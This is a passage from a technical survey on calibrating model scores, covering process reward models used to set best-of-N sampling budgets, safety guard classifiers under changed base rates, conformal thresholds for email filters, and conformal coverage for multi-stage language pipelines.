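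The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less secure than the general finding that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't predict training success. The reference judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family. In two settings, Raychev and colleagues showed pairs of stories from the best-rated policies to a different judge. It preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, or 52.5%. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, the reference judge's ratings would imply about 75%. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by the verdict-only judge began with the same line.

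## Process reward models used to set a sampling budget

A program can check the answer to a mathematical problem, so developers can train a reward model on correctness instead of people's preferences. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, even an unfinished one. Best-of-N uses only the order of these scores, but some programs also treat a score as the probability that the solution will be correct and use it to decide how many solutions to generate for each problem. If the score overstates that probability, these programs generate too few solutions.

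### What the score estimates

To label a partial solution, developers have a language model complete it several times. The label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer, so if 12 of 16 do, it is 0.75. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) credits this method to the researchers behind Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model. The process reward model learns to predict this fraction from the problem and the steps so far. Training minimizes log-loss, so with enough data the best score is the true chance of success. *FunPRM* (2026), which applies the method to computer code, interprets the score this way.

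Some training labels don't support reading a process reward model's score as the probability that a partial solution will end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes "hard" labels, which are 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a partial solution has a 10% chance of ending correctly, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 completions succeeds. A model trained on hard labels should therefore score it about 0.81.

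Other labels record whether the steps so far are correct, but a correct start can still lead to a wrong answer. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) kept the first 90% of the reasoning in correct solutions and had a language model rewrite the rest. For short solutions to hard problems, the new endings were correct only 74% of the time on average.

The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which trains a model's confidence on success rates of this kind, notes that each rate is specific to the model that produced the answers. Nothing in a process reward model's input identifies the model that will continue. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts:

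score − q_use = (score − q_train) + (q_train − q_use)

Here q_train is the chance of success for the model that produced the training labels, and q_use is the chance of success for the model that continues the solution when the score is used. Suppose the score is 0.8, q_train is 0.7 and q_use is 0.3. The total error is 0.5, of which 0.1 comes from the scorer and 0.4 from the change of model. More labels from the first model could remove only the scorer's 0.1.

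### From a probability to a number of samples

Let p be the chance that one sampled solution is correct. If a program draws N solutions independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^N. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, it needs

1 − (1 − p)^N ≥ C

Moving terms gives (1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

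N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses C = 0.99 and shows what happens when the true p is 0.1.

| Estimated p | Samples | Actual chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.47 | 8 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 99% |

Overestimating p lowers accuracy, while underestimating it only wastes computing time. The formula also assumes that the program can identify a correct solution once it has one, which is a separate task for the process reward model.

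### Budgets from uncalibrated scores

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Know What You Don't Know*, a study from MIT and IBM. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Qwen models specialized in mathematics, and two "R1" models trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its developers trained it on labels filtered for agreement between human and automated sources, so its score was not purely a success rate.

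To estimate true success rates, the researchers had each model write eight solutions to a problem, then complete every partial solution eight more times. They calibrated on 500 problems from the MATH training set, then tested on MATH500, which contains similar problems, and on 60 harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after their repair.

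| Model | MATH500, raw | MATH500, calibrated | AIME, raw | AIME, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

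Nearly all of the raw error was overestimation. A scorer that always gave 0 would roughly match the 0.004 in the top row, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only about 0.4% of AIME problems.

The researchers then used the scores to set the budget, with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples per problem. In best-of-N, the program must choose N before it has any solutions, so the process reward model scores the problem alone. With raw scores, the average budget was 1.04 samples on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. A budget of one sample requires a score of at least 0.99, so the model rated success as almost certain on nearly every problem. The scores may be this high because an empty solution contains no mistakes.

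All six models also had the same average budget because the scorer received the same input for each, even though their single-sample accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 23% to 80%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.467 with the budget set from raw scores, about the same as with one sample. It scored 0.644 when it always drew 64 samples.

### A cautious estimate instead of an average

The repair replaces the scorer's single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. Park and colleagues fitted a separate version for each language model by fine-tuning a small number of the scorer's parameters. For a quantile level β, an estimate r and a measured success rate y, the loss is

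β × max(0, y − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − y)

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for an estimate that is 0.2 too high and 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low. The loss is lowest when 10% of the measured rates fall below the estimate.

The average p is a poor basis for setting the budget because the number of samples needed rises steeply as p falls. Suppose two equally common kinds of problem get the same score, but one has a p of 0.84 and the other a p of 0.10. The average is 0.47, which gives a budget of 8 samples. That almost always yields a correct solution to the easier kind but does so only 57% of the time for the harder kind, so the overall rate is 78% instead of the target of 99%. The 10% quantile is 0.10, which gives a budget of 44 samples and meets the target for both kinds.

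Park and colleagues use conformal prediction to prove that the chance of success is at least C(1 − β′), where β′ is at least β. With their settings, this lower bound is at most 89%, so caution doesn't guarantee the full 99%. The proof also requires an unlimited budget, perfect selection, and test problems drawn from the same population as the calibration problems. AIME problems are not drawn from that population.

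Temperature scaling was not enough because it keeps any raw score above 0.5 above 0.5, so a problem with such a score could never receive more than 7 samples. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can lower the score further, but they still give the same budget to all problems with the same raw score. The fine-tuned scorer can also use the problem's text and the position of the current step. In the tests, the simpler methods often helped with weak models, whose success rates the raw scores consistently overestimated, but they typically failed on AIME.

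### How well the savings hold up

The table shows accuracy with the Qwen scorer and, in brackets, the share of the 64 samples that the calibrated method used. The method used the calibrated scores only to set the budget and picked the answer with the original scores.

| Model | MATH500, 64 samples | MATH500, raw | MATH500, calibrated | AIME, 64 samples | AIME, raw | AIME, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
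| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.462 (64%) | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.017 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 | 0.467 | 0.622 (36%) | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.033 (97%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.766 | 0.697 | 0.754 (25%) | 0.150 | 0.096 | 0.152 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.837 (23%) | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.189 (91%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.804 (34%) | 0.183 | 0.084 | 0.122 (97%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.857 (31%) | 0.267 | 0.143 | 0.180 (96%) |

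On MATH500, calibration preserved most of the benefit of sampling while using a quarter to two thirds of the full budget of 64 samples per problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.622 with 36% of the samples, or about 23 per problem. But these results don't include a fixed budget of 23 samples for every problem, so they don't show how much of the reduction comes from adapting the budget and how much from 64 being more than most problems need.

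Results with Math-Shepherd as the scorer suggest that the second explanation matters. Its raw scores led to an average of 5.5 samples on MATH500. With that budget, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an accuracy of 0.844, compared with 0.835 using calibrated scores and 0.846 using all 64 samples. Calibrated scores led to more samples than raw scores for all six models, but to lower accuracy for two. The raw Qwen scores probably lowered accuracy so much because a budget of one sample leaves no other answers to choose from.

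On AIME, the calibrated method used 91–100% of the budget, so it saved little, and it was less accurate than the fixed budget for three of the six models. For R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 16 of 60 problems to fewer than 11. A 4% cut in samples can hardly explain that drop, and the paper gives no other reason. The fixed-budget figures appear to come from one run each, while the others are averages over 100 trials, so chance may account for much of the difference, including the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

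Measuring success with only eight completions per partial solution may have raised the sampling budgets. If a partial solution has a 25% chance of success, all eight completions fail 10% of the time. A scorer that perfectly predicted the 10% quantile of these measurements would therefore give 0 to any partial solution with a chance of 25% or less, and the program would draw the maximum of 64 samples, even though 17 would be enough at a true chance of 25%. More completions per partial solution would reduce this effect.

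A more basic flaw is that the rule draws the most samples for the problems the model is least likely to solve. At a p of 0.004, the formula gives about 1,150 samples, so stopping at 64 will usually produce no correct solution. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a program could instead answer "I don't know" or pass the problem to a stronger model. A rule based on costs would do this automatically. After n samples, one more raises the chance of having a correct solution by p(1 − p)^n. If each sample costs 1% of what a correct answer is worth, the program should draw 7 samples at a p of 0.47, 22 at 0.1 and none at 0.004.

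More samples can reduce accuracy if the scorer chooses poorly. On MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy was 0.756 with a single sample but 0.628 when ReasonEval, another process reward model, chose among 64 solutions. Calibrating the budget can't correct this, because the drop comes from the scorer's poor choices, not the number of samples.

The researchers also tried beam search, which keeps the eight best partial solutions, extends each in eight ways and repeats. In this setting, the budget can be based on scores of reasoning the model has already generated. When the calibrated scores set the number of extensions, accuracy on AIME matched or beat ordinary beam search for five of the six models, and those other than Llama-3.2-1B used 45–74% of the usual budget. The researchers ran each search only once, so these gains are less certain than the MATH500 results.

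### Optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces the three quantiles with a complete curve. Quantile regression fits each level separately, so it can put the 40% quantile below the 30% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. The paper's method learns an optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. In one dimension such a map preserves order, so the quantiles can't cross. A program can read any quantile from the curve without retraining.

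The program can then use the whole distribution to set the budget. It computes the chance of at least one correct solution at each of several quantile levels, averages these chances, and picks the smallest N for which the average reaches C. In the example with success rates of 0.84 and 0.10, this gives 38 samples, compared with 8 from the average rate and 44 from the cautious one. With 38 samples, the program meets the 99% target on average across both kinds of problem, but not for the harder kind alone.

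With the Qwen scorer, optimal transport reduced the ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. The comparison somewhat favours optimal transport because the quantile-regression baseline trains a single layer on the scorer's stored internal states, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned parts of the scorer. The MATH500 figures also include problems used for fitting. On AIME, the remaining error was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models, still too high for a budget formula.

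With Math-Shepherd as the scorer, both recalibration methods left AIME scores worse calibrated than the raw scores. For R1-Llama-8B, optimal transport raised the ECE from 0.220 to 0.544. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable ranking by the scorer and to differences between the calibration and test problems. In best-of-N, optimal transport produced a wide range of budgets, and accuracy rose steadily with the budget. Raw scores gave nearly the same small budget whatever the target.

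### Learning from counts

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address the noise in the training labels. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the fraction of 16 completions that succeed has a standard deviation of 0.125, so ordinary training forces the scorer to fit a good deal of luck. Their scorer, BetaPRM, instead predicts a beta distribution over the chance of success, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. Training rewards it for giving a high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes out of 16. The uncertainty of a step's score is

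σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Two steps may both have a μ of 0.8, but a κ of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.2, while a κ of 63 gives 0.05.

BetaPRM's sampling method starts by drawing a few solutions instead of using the formula for N. It stops if the top solution's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, is higher than every other solution's score plus that solution's margin. Otherwise it returns to a doubtful step in a competing solution and samples new continuations from there. On four sets of math problems with images, the method used 17–34% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 solutions and was 0.7 to 2 percentage points more accurate.

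Without information about which scores were uncertain, the same procedure usually used the fewest tokens but was less accurate. On one of the sets, MathVision, accuracy was 21.4% with a standard process reward model's scores alone, compared with 26.0% with BetaPRM. These results are not evidence that a μ of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success, because stopping depends on whether one solution leads the others.

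### Bayesian belief and a change of model

Qiao and colleagues found that BetaPRM's average ECE was 0.286, worse than the 0.257 of a standard process reward model. Modelling the noise in the labels doesn't help when a different model continues the solution. Their own method, BayesianPRM, tries to correct both kinds of error. It has 20 small output networks, each of which gives a score. Another network, trained on held-out counts, gives more weight to the outputs it expects to be reliable for the current partial solution. The program then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that output's score, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

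This last step pulls the score strongly toward the lowest output. If two outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 start with equal weights, the lower one ends up with 98% of the weight and the final score is 0.604. But the score can never fall below the lowest output. If all 20 outputs are close to 0.8 because a strong model produced the labels, the score stays close to 0.8 even when the model that will continue is weak and has a 30% chance of success. The step reduces overestimation in general but doesn't measure how much the change of model matters.

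On four sets of problems with images, BayesianPRM's average ECE was 0.186. ECE fell to 0.126 when the researchers relabelled the held-out data using the model that would continue the solutions, which suggests that it still matters which model supplies the labels. They also compared BayesianPRM with other repairs fitted to the same relabelled data. The last column shows accuracy when the scores set the budget, up to 16 samples.

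| Repair | ECE | Accuracy, 16 samples | Accuracy, adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.126 | 56.8% | 56.1% |

BayesianPRM cut the ECE by a third compared with quantile regression, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point with either budget. Qiao and colleagues set the strength of the cautious step by hand and note that the best setting varies between datasets and models. If a scorer underestimates success, the step makes the error worse. BayesianPRM doesn't report how many samples the adaptive method used, so we don't know whether the better-calibrated scores saved any computing time.

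## Safety classifiers run at a fixed threshold

Companies that offer chatbots often run a second model, called a guard model, that scores how likely a user's prompt or the chatbot's answer is to be harmful. A program then allows the text, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer, usually by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. The probability that a message scoring 0.9 is harmful depends on how common harmful messages are where the guard runs, so a rule such as "block at 0.9" may not require 90% certainty.

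Most guard models are language models trained to write a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) points out that the label gives a decision at a built-in threshold but no confidence score. Developers compute a score by applying the softmax function to only the logits of the two label words.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on a test set in which a share π₀ of the examples is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an example with score s is harmful are

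s / (1 − s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

where P(s | harmful) is the share of harmful examples that get the score s. If the share of harmful messages in real use is π, only the last factor changes. Dividing by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀] × [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful. If half the test examples are harmful but only one in a thousand real messages is, the odds for a real message with that score are 9 × 1/999 ≈ 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9%.

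| Score, calibrated where half are harmful | Probability of harm where 1 in 50 is harmful | Probability of harm where 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 91% |

The correction assumes that the shares of harmful and harmless examples differ between the two settings, but that the examples within each class look the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. The assumption may not hold for guard models. Some test sets include many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "how to kill a mosquito". If ordinary users write fewer of these, harmless messages will get a score of 0.9 less often than in the test, and the true probability that a message with that score is harmful will be above 0.9%.

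Even the best possible classifier needs this correction, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows. A badly calibrated one needs recalibrating first, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds. If a guard gives 0.99 when it should give 0.9, its odds are 11 times what they should be, both before and after the correction. On the balanced test set, the guard's probability is only nine percentage points too high, but in real use the corrected probability is 9% when it should be 0.9%.

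### What happens to a policy that blocks at 0.9

Suppose a safety classifier gives a score of at least 0.9 to 80% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, and a program blocks every message that scores 0.9 or higher. On a test set with 500 of each, the program blocks 400 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked messages are harmful. Among a million real messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it blocks 800 harmful messages and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of the blocked messages are harmful.

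A balanced test set hides this because the guard's behaviour on each class hasn't changed. Recall (the share of harmful messages caught) is still 80%, and the false-positive rate is still 2%. ECE doesn't reveal the problem either, because it compares the scores with frequencies in the test set. Researchers still have a good reason to balance their tests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses a balanced test because one with only harmful items would reward a moderator that flags everything.

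Blocking at a score of 0.9 could still be the right policy. Under the threshold rule, blocking a message with a 0.9% chance of being harmful is worthwhile if a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false block. But it is a mistake to choose the threshold because you expect nine in ten blocks at that score to be correct.

Hu measures the cost of a moderator as

(1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

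where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the open language models tested, OLMo-2-7B did best when harmful content was rare, with a false-positive rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%. At one harmful message in a thousand and equal costs, it scores 0.098, but a program that flagged nothing would score 0.001. OLMo becomes worth running only when a miss is more than about 210 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio would be lower if ordinary harmless messages were easier to classify than the benchmark's.

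An operator also has to estimate π. *Safety Reconstructed*, a 2026 study of guard models discussed below, notes that it is often unknown. The operator could try to infer it from the share of messages the guard flags. With the 80% and 2% rates above, the guard would flag 2.08% of messages. But if the false-positive rate were really 2.1%, the estimate would be off by 0.13 percentage points, more than the true value of 0.1%. Labelling a random sample avoids that problem but takes a lot of work, since 10,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones.

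### How well guard scores are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. Guards such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the best-calibrated guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.10, with WildGuard at 0.144 on prompts and MD-Judge at 0.114 on answers.

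They also found that a guard's score for an answer partly measures the prompt. When they replaced the chatbot's answer with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. The score is therefore not the probability that the answer itself is harmful, even if a program treats it as one.

More accurate guards have not solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing guards with the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows four of the 13. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures ranking, and F1 combines precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5. Higher is better for both.

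| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.085 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the least reliable confidence of the four. Some of the weakest guards in the study had an even higher ECE, so this result doesn't show that stronger guards are generally worse calibrated. The calibration averages include a set of entirely harmless prompts that the ranking averages leave out. Without that set, WildGuard's ECE would be 0.088 and LLaDA-Guard's 0.077, and the gap between them would be about half as large. Some of the measured error may also come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since each benchmark uses its own definition.

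In Hu's results, the average ECE depends heavily on the mix of examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model used as a moderator, had an ECE of 0.368 on the balanced set. Its ECE was 0.030 on the harmful items, but it was 0.730 on the harmless ones because the model confidently flagged 85% of them. If nearly all real messages were harmless and resembled the harmless ones in the test, the model's ECE in use would be about 0.73.

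### Scores stuck at 0 and 1

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter guard of this kind with a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a score. Both judge text and images. They were about equally accurate on harmful answers, with F1 scores of 0.766 for the reasoning guard and 0.773 for the other.

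*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), a companion study of text guards, compared a label-only guard with a reasoning guard. When Na set the threshold so that at most 1% of harmless texts would be flagged, the label-only guard had a recall of 44.8% and the reasoning guard had a recall of 10.1%. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, while 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1.

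The guards in these comparisons differ in more than reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about whether reasoning causes the difference, because it compares the same models with reasoning on and off. At a 1% false-positive rate, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a recall of 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy.

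They also stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. In one case, the score of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. By the end, the model is predicting a label that follows a written argument for that label, so the score probably reflects how well the label fits the argument more than how likely the text is to be harmful.

Rescaling cannot fix such scores, because texts that had the same score before will have the same score after. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. However the scores are rescaled, a threshold can block either all the texts scored 1, for a false-positive rate of 5%, or none of them, for a recall of zero. No threshold can keep false positives below 1% and still catch any harmful texts.

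A developer could still calibrate this guard. On a balanced test set, 94% of the texts scored 1 are harmful, so replacing 1 with 0.94 makes the score accurate. Where one text in a thousand is harmful, the corrected score is 0.016. But every flagged text gets the same score, so the program can't use it to tell which ones are more likely to be harmful.

Temperature scaling spreads out scores that are very close to 1 but keeps their order. As Na notes, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order, so scaling doesn't change it. Any harmless texts that scored among the highest before scaling will still do so afterward.

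Ranking texts more accurately requires new information about each one. Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from runs with and without reasoning. They tested this on detecting answers that a source document does not support, not on detecting harmful text. On one Covid dataset, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 79.2% for the average, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence is less promising. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, stated confidence gave zero recall at the same false-positive rate on several safety datasets.

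### Rescaling and correcting for context

When scores are informative but too extreme, temperature scaling works well on data similar to the data it was fitted on. Hu fitted one temperature per general-purpose model on half the items and tested it on the rest, which cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A single temperature also reduced the ECE of Na's label-only guard from 0.043 to 0.015. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, the gains nearly vanished. WildGuard's ECE on prompts fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and MD-Judge's ECE on answers rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

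Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard an empty input and notes the probability of each label, which shows how far the guard leans towards one label before reading anything. The method divides the later probabilities by these values and rescales them to add up to 1. If an empty input gets 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", a message scored 0.6 for "unsafe" ends up at

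(0.6 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.1 + 0.4 / 0.9) = 0.93

This multiplies the odds by 9, as changing the base rate from 10% to 50% would. It removes the guard's built-in bias, but the operator still has to correct for the real base rate.

The method lowered the average ECE on prompts by 0.002 to 0.029 for five of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested, but raised it from 0.144 to 0.241 for WildGuard. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the model's odds of harm by about 200. A variant that uses the average over a batch of real messages instead of an empty input worsened prompt calibration for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the share of harmful examples differs between datasets.

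### Scoring the text instead of the label

LLaDA-Guard, from Lek and colleagues, asks which label better explains the text. It hides some of the words, measures how well a language model can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe, and repeats this with the label "safe". The score is

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

and its sigmoid is the probability of harm if both classes are equally common. In practice, the program hides 15% of the words at a time and averages over three random selections.

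With the score in this form, the operator can correct for the base rate just by adding log(π / (1 − π)) to s. If one text in a thousand is harmful, this term is −6.9, so a text needs a score above 6.9, rather than 0, to be more likely harmful than not.

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE and Brier score of the 13 guards, but it's unclear how much of this comes from the scoring method. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained model predict the label directly, its average F1 fell by about 0.04, but they didn't report how its calibration changed. They also trained the score to separate safe from unsafe examples, using equal numbers of each, so the score is not purely a comparison of likelihoods.

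### Setting the threshold from measured false positives

An operator can also choose the threshold without treating the score as a probability, by counting false positives on harmless messages. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common harmful messages are, so the operator needs neither π nor any harmful examples to set the threshold.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for phishing and spam emails using conformal prediction. They scored 2,000 legitimate emails, then computed for each new email

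p = (1 + number of legitimate emails with a score at least as high) / 2,001

If the program acts only when p is at most 0.01, the chance that it acts on a legitimate email is at most 1%, provided that new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000. The proposed policy is to block an email when p is at most 0.005, send it to a specialist when p is above 0.005 but at most 0.01, send it to an analyst when p is above 0.01 but at most 0.10, and let the rest through. The table compares this method with a threshold chosen on a validation set. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then recall.

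| Classifier | Distinct scores | Validation threshold, 1% limit | Conformal, 1% limit | Conformal, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% | 0.1%, 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% | 0.0%, 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression led to the same decisions as the validation threshold for Claude and GPT-4o. Each model gave only 10 or 11 distinct scores, and rescaling them can't create new places to set the threshold.

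The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. If the true false-positive rate was 4%, the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set should have produced about 68 false alarms, far more than the 17 that a 1% limit allows. A careful count of those false alarms should have ruled out that threshold for Claude. The way the researchers handled tied scores, or a difference between the datasets, may explain why it did not.

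The right limit still depends on the base rate. If one email in a thousand were malicious, about 10% of the emails Claude flagged at the 1% limit would be malicious, which may be acceptable for a review queue but not for automatic blocking. At the 0.1% limit, about half of the emails BERT flagged would be malicious. Claude would catch only 4% of malicious emails at that limit, because it produces too few distinct scores to allow a better threshold.

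Averaging several runs can produce finer scores. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs instead of using one, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. At the 1% limit, recall rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

The limit holds only for the kind of harmless message used to set the threshold. With a threshold set on legitimate emails from the company Enron, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection, twice the limit. Bista and colleagues therefore advise collecting new legitimate examples and resetting the threshold whenever the model or its prompt changes.

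## Calibrating a whole pipeline and the decision at its end

Conformal prediction, which set the email filter's limit on false positives, can also give a guarantee about how often several models working in sequence produce acceptable outputs. The last module in the pipeline still has to choose an action, and the kind of calibration it needs depends on the consequences of its actions.

### Split conformal prediction

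Split conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For 90% coverage, a developer takes four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each example, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits. A common choice is 1 minus the classifier's score for that label.
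3. Sort the n results and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, output every label whose nonconformity score is at most q.

With 99 examples, q is the 90th smallest result. If q is 0.7, the set contains every label that the classifier scores at 0.3 or higher. An image with scores of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "background" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

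If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. It holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces large sets.

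### Why 95% per stage is not 95% overall

Suppose a pipeline has three stages and each is right 95% of the time. How often all three are right depends on how their errors overlap, as with an agent's steps. If the errors are independent, the rate is 0.95³ = 85.7%. The pipeline does worst when the errors never coincide, failing in 5% + 5% + 5% = 15% of cases. A developer who knows nothing about the overlap can therefore guarantee only 85%.

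The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the stages. For 95% coverage overall, each of the three stages needs 98.3%. This works however the errors overlap, but when they coincide, the pipeline reaches 98.3% overall and its sets are larger than 95% coverage requires.

### One threshold for three stages

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) replaces the separate thresholds with a single one. The developer runs the whole pipeline on the n calibration examples, records the largest of the stages' nonconformity scores for each example, and applies split conformal prediction to these largest scores. For a sentence with scores of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10, the developer records 0.40. All three scores are below a common threshold exactly when the largest is, so a guarantee for the largest score covers the whole pipeline, however the stages' errors overlap. For a target of 1 − α, the coverage is at least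 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Kotte tested PASC on a language pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organization. The calibration set had 1,000 sentences of news text and the test set had 500. One baseline set a separate threshold for each stage at the overall target, and the other used the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often all three stages passed.

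| Target | Separate thresholds | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

These figures measure how often all three models were confident enough, not how often they were correct, because Kotte computes the nonconformity scores from each model's predicted label instead of the true label. A pipeline that was confidently wrong about every sentence could therefore have 100% coverage. Kotte says that PASC does not make an incorrect pipeline correct, but also presents it as an answer to whether users can trust the full output. To guarantee correctness, a developer would need the true label for every stage of each calibration example.

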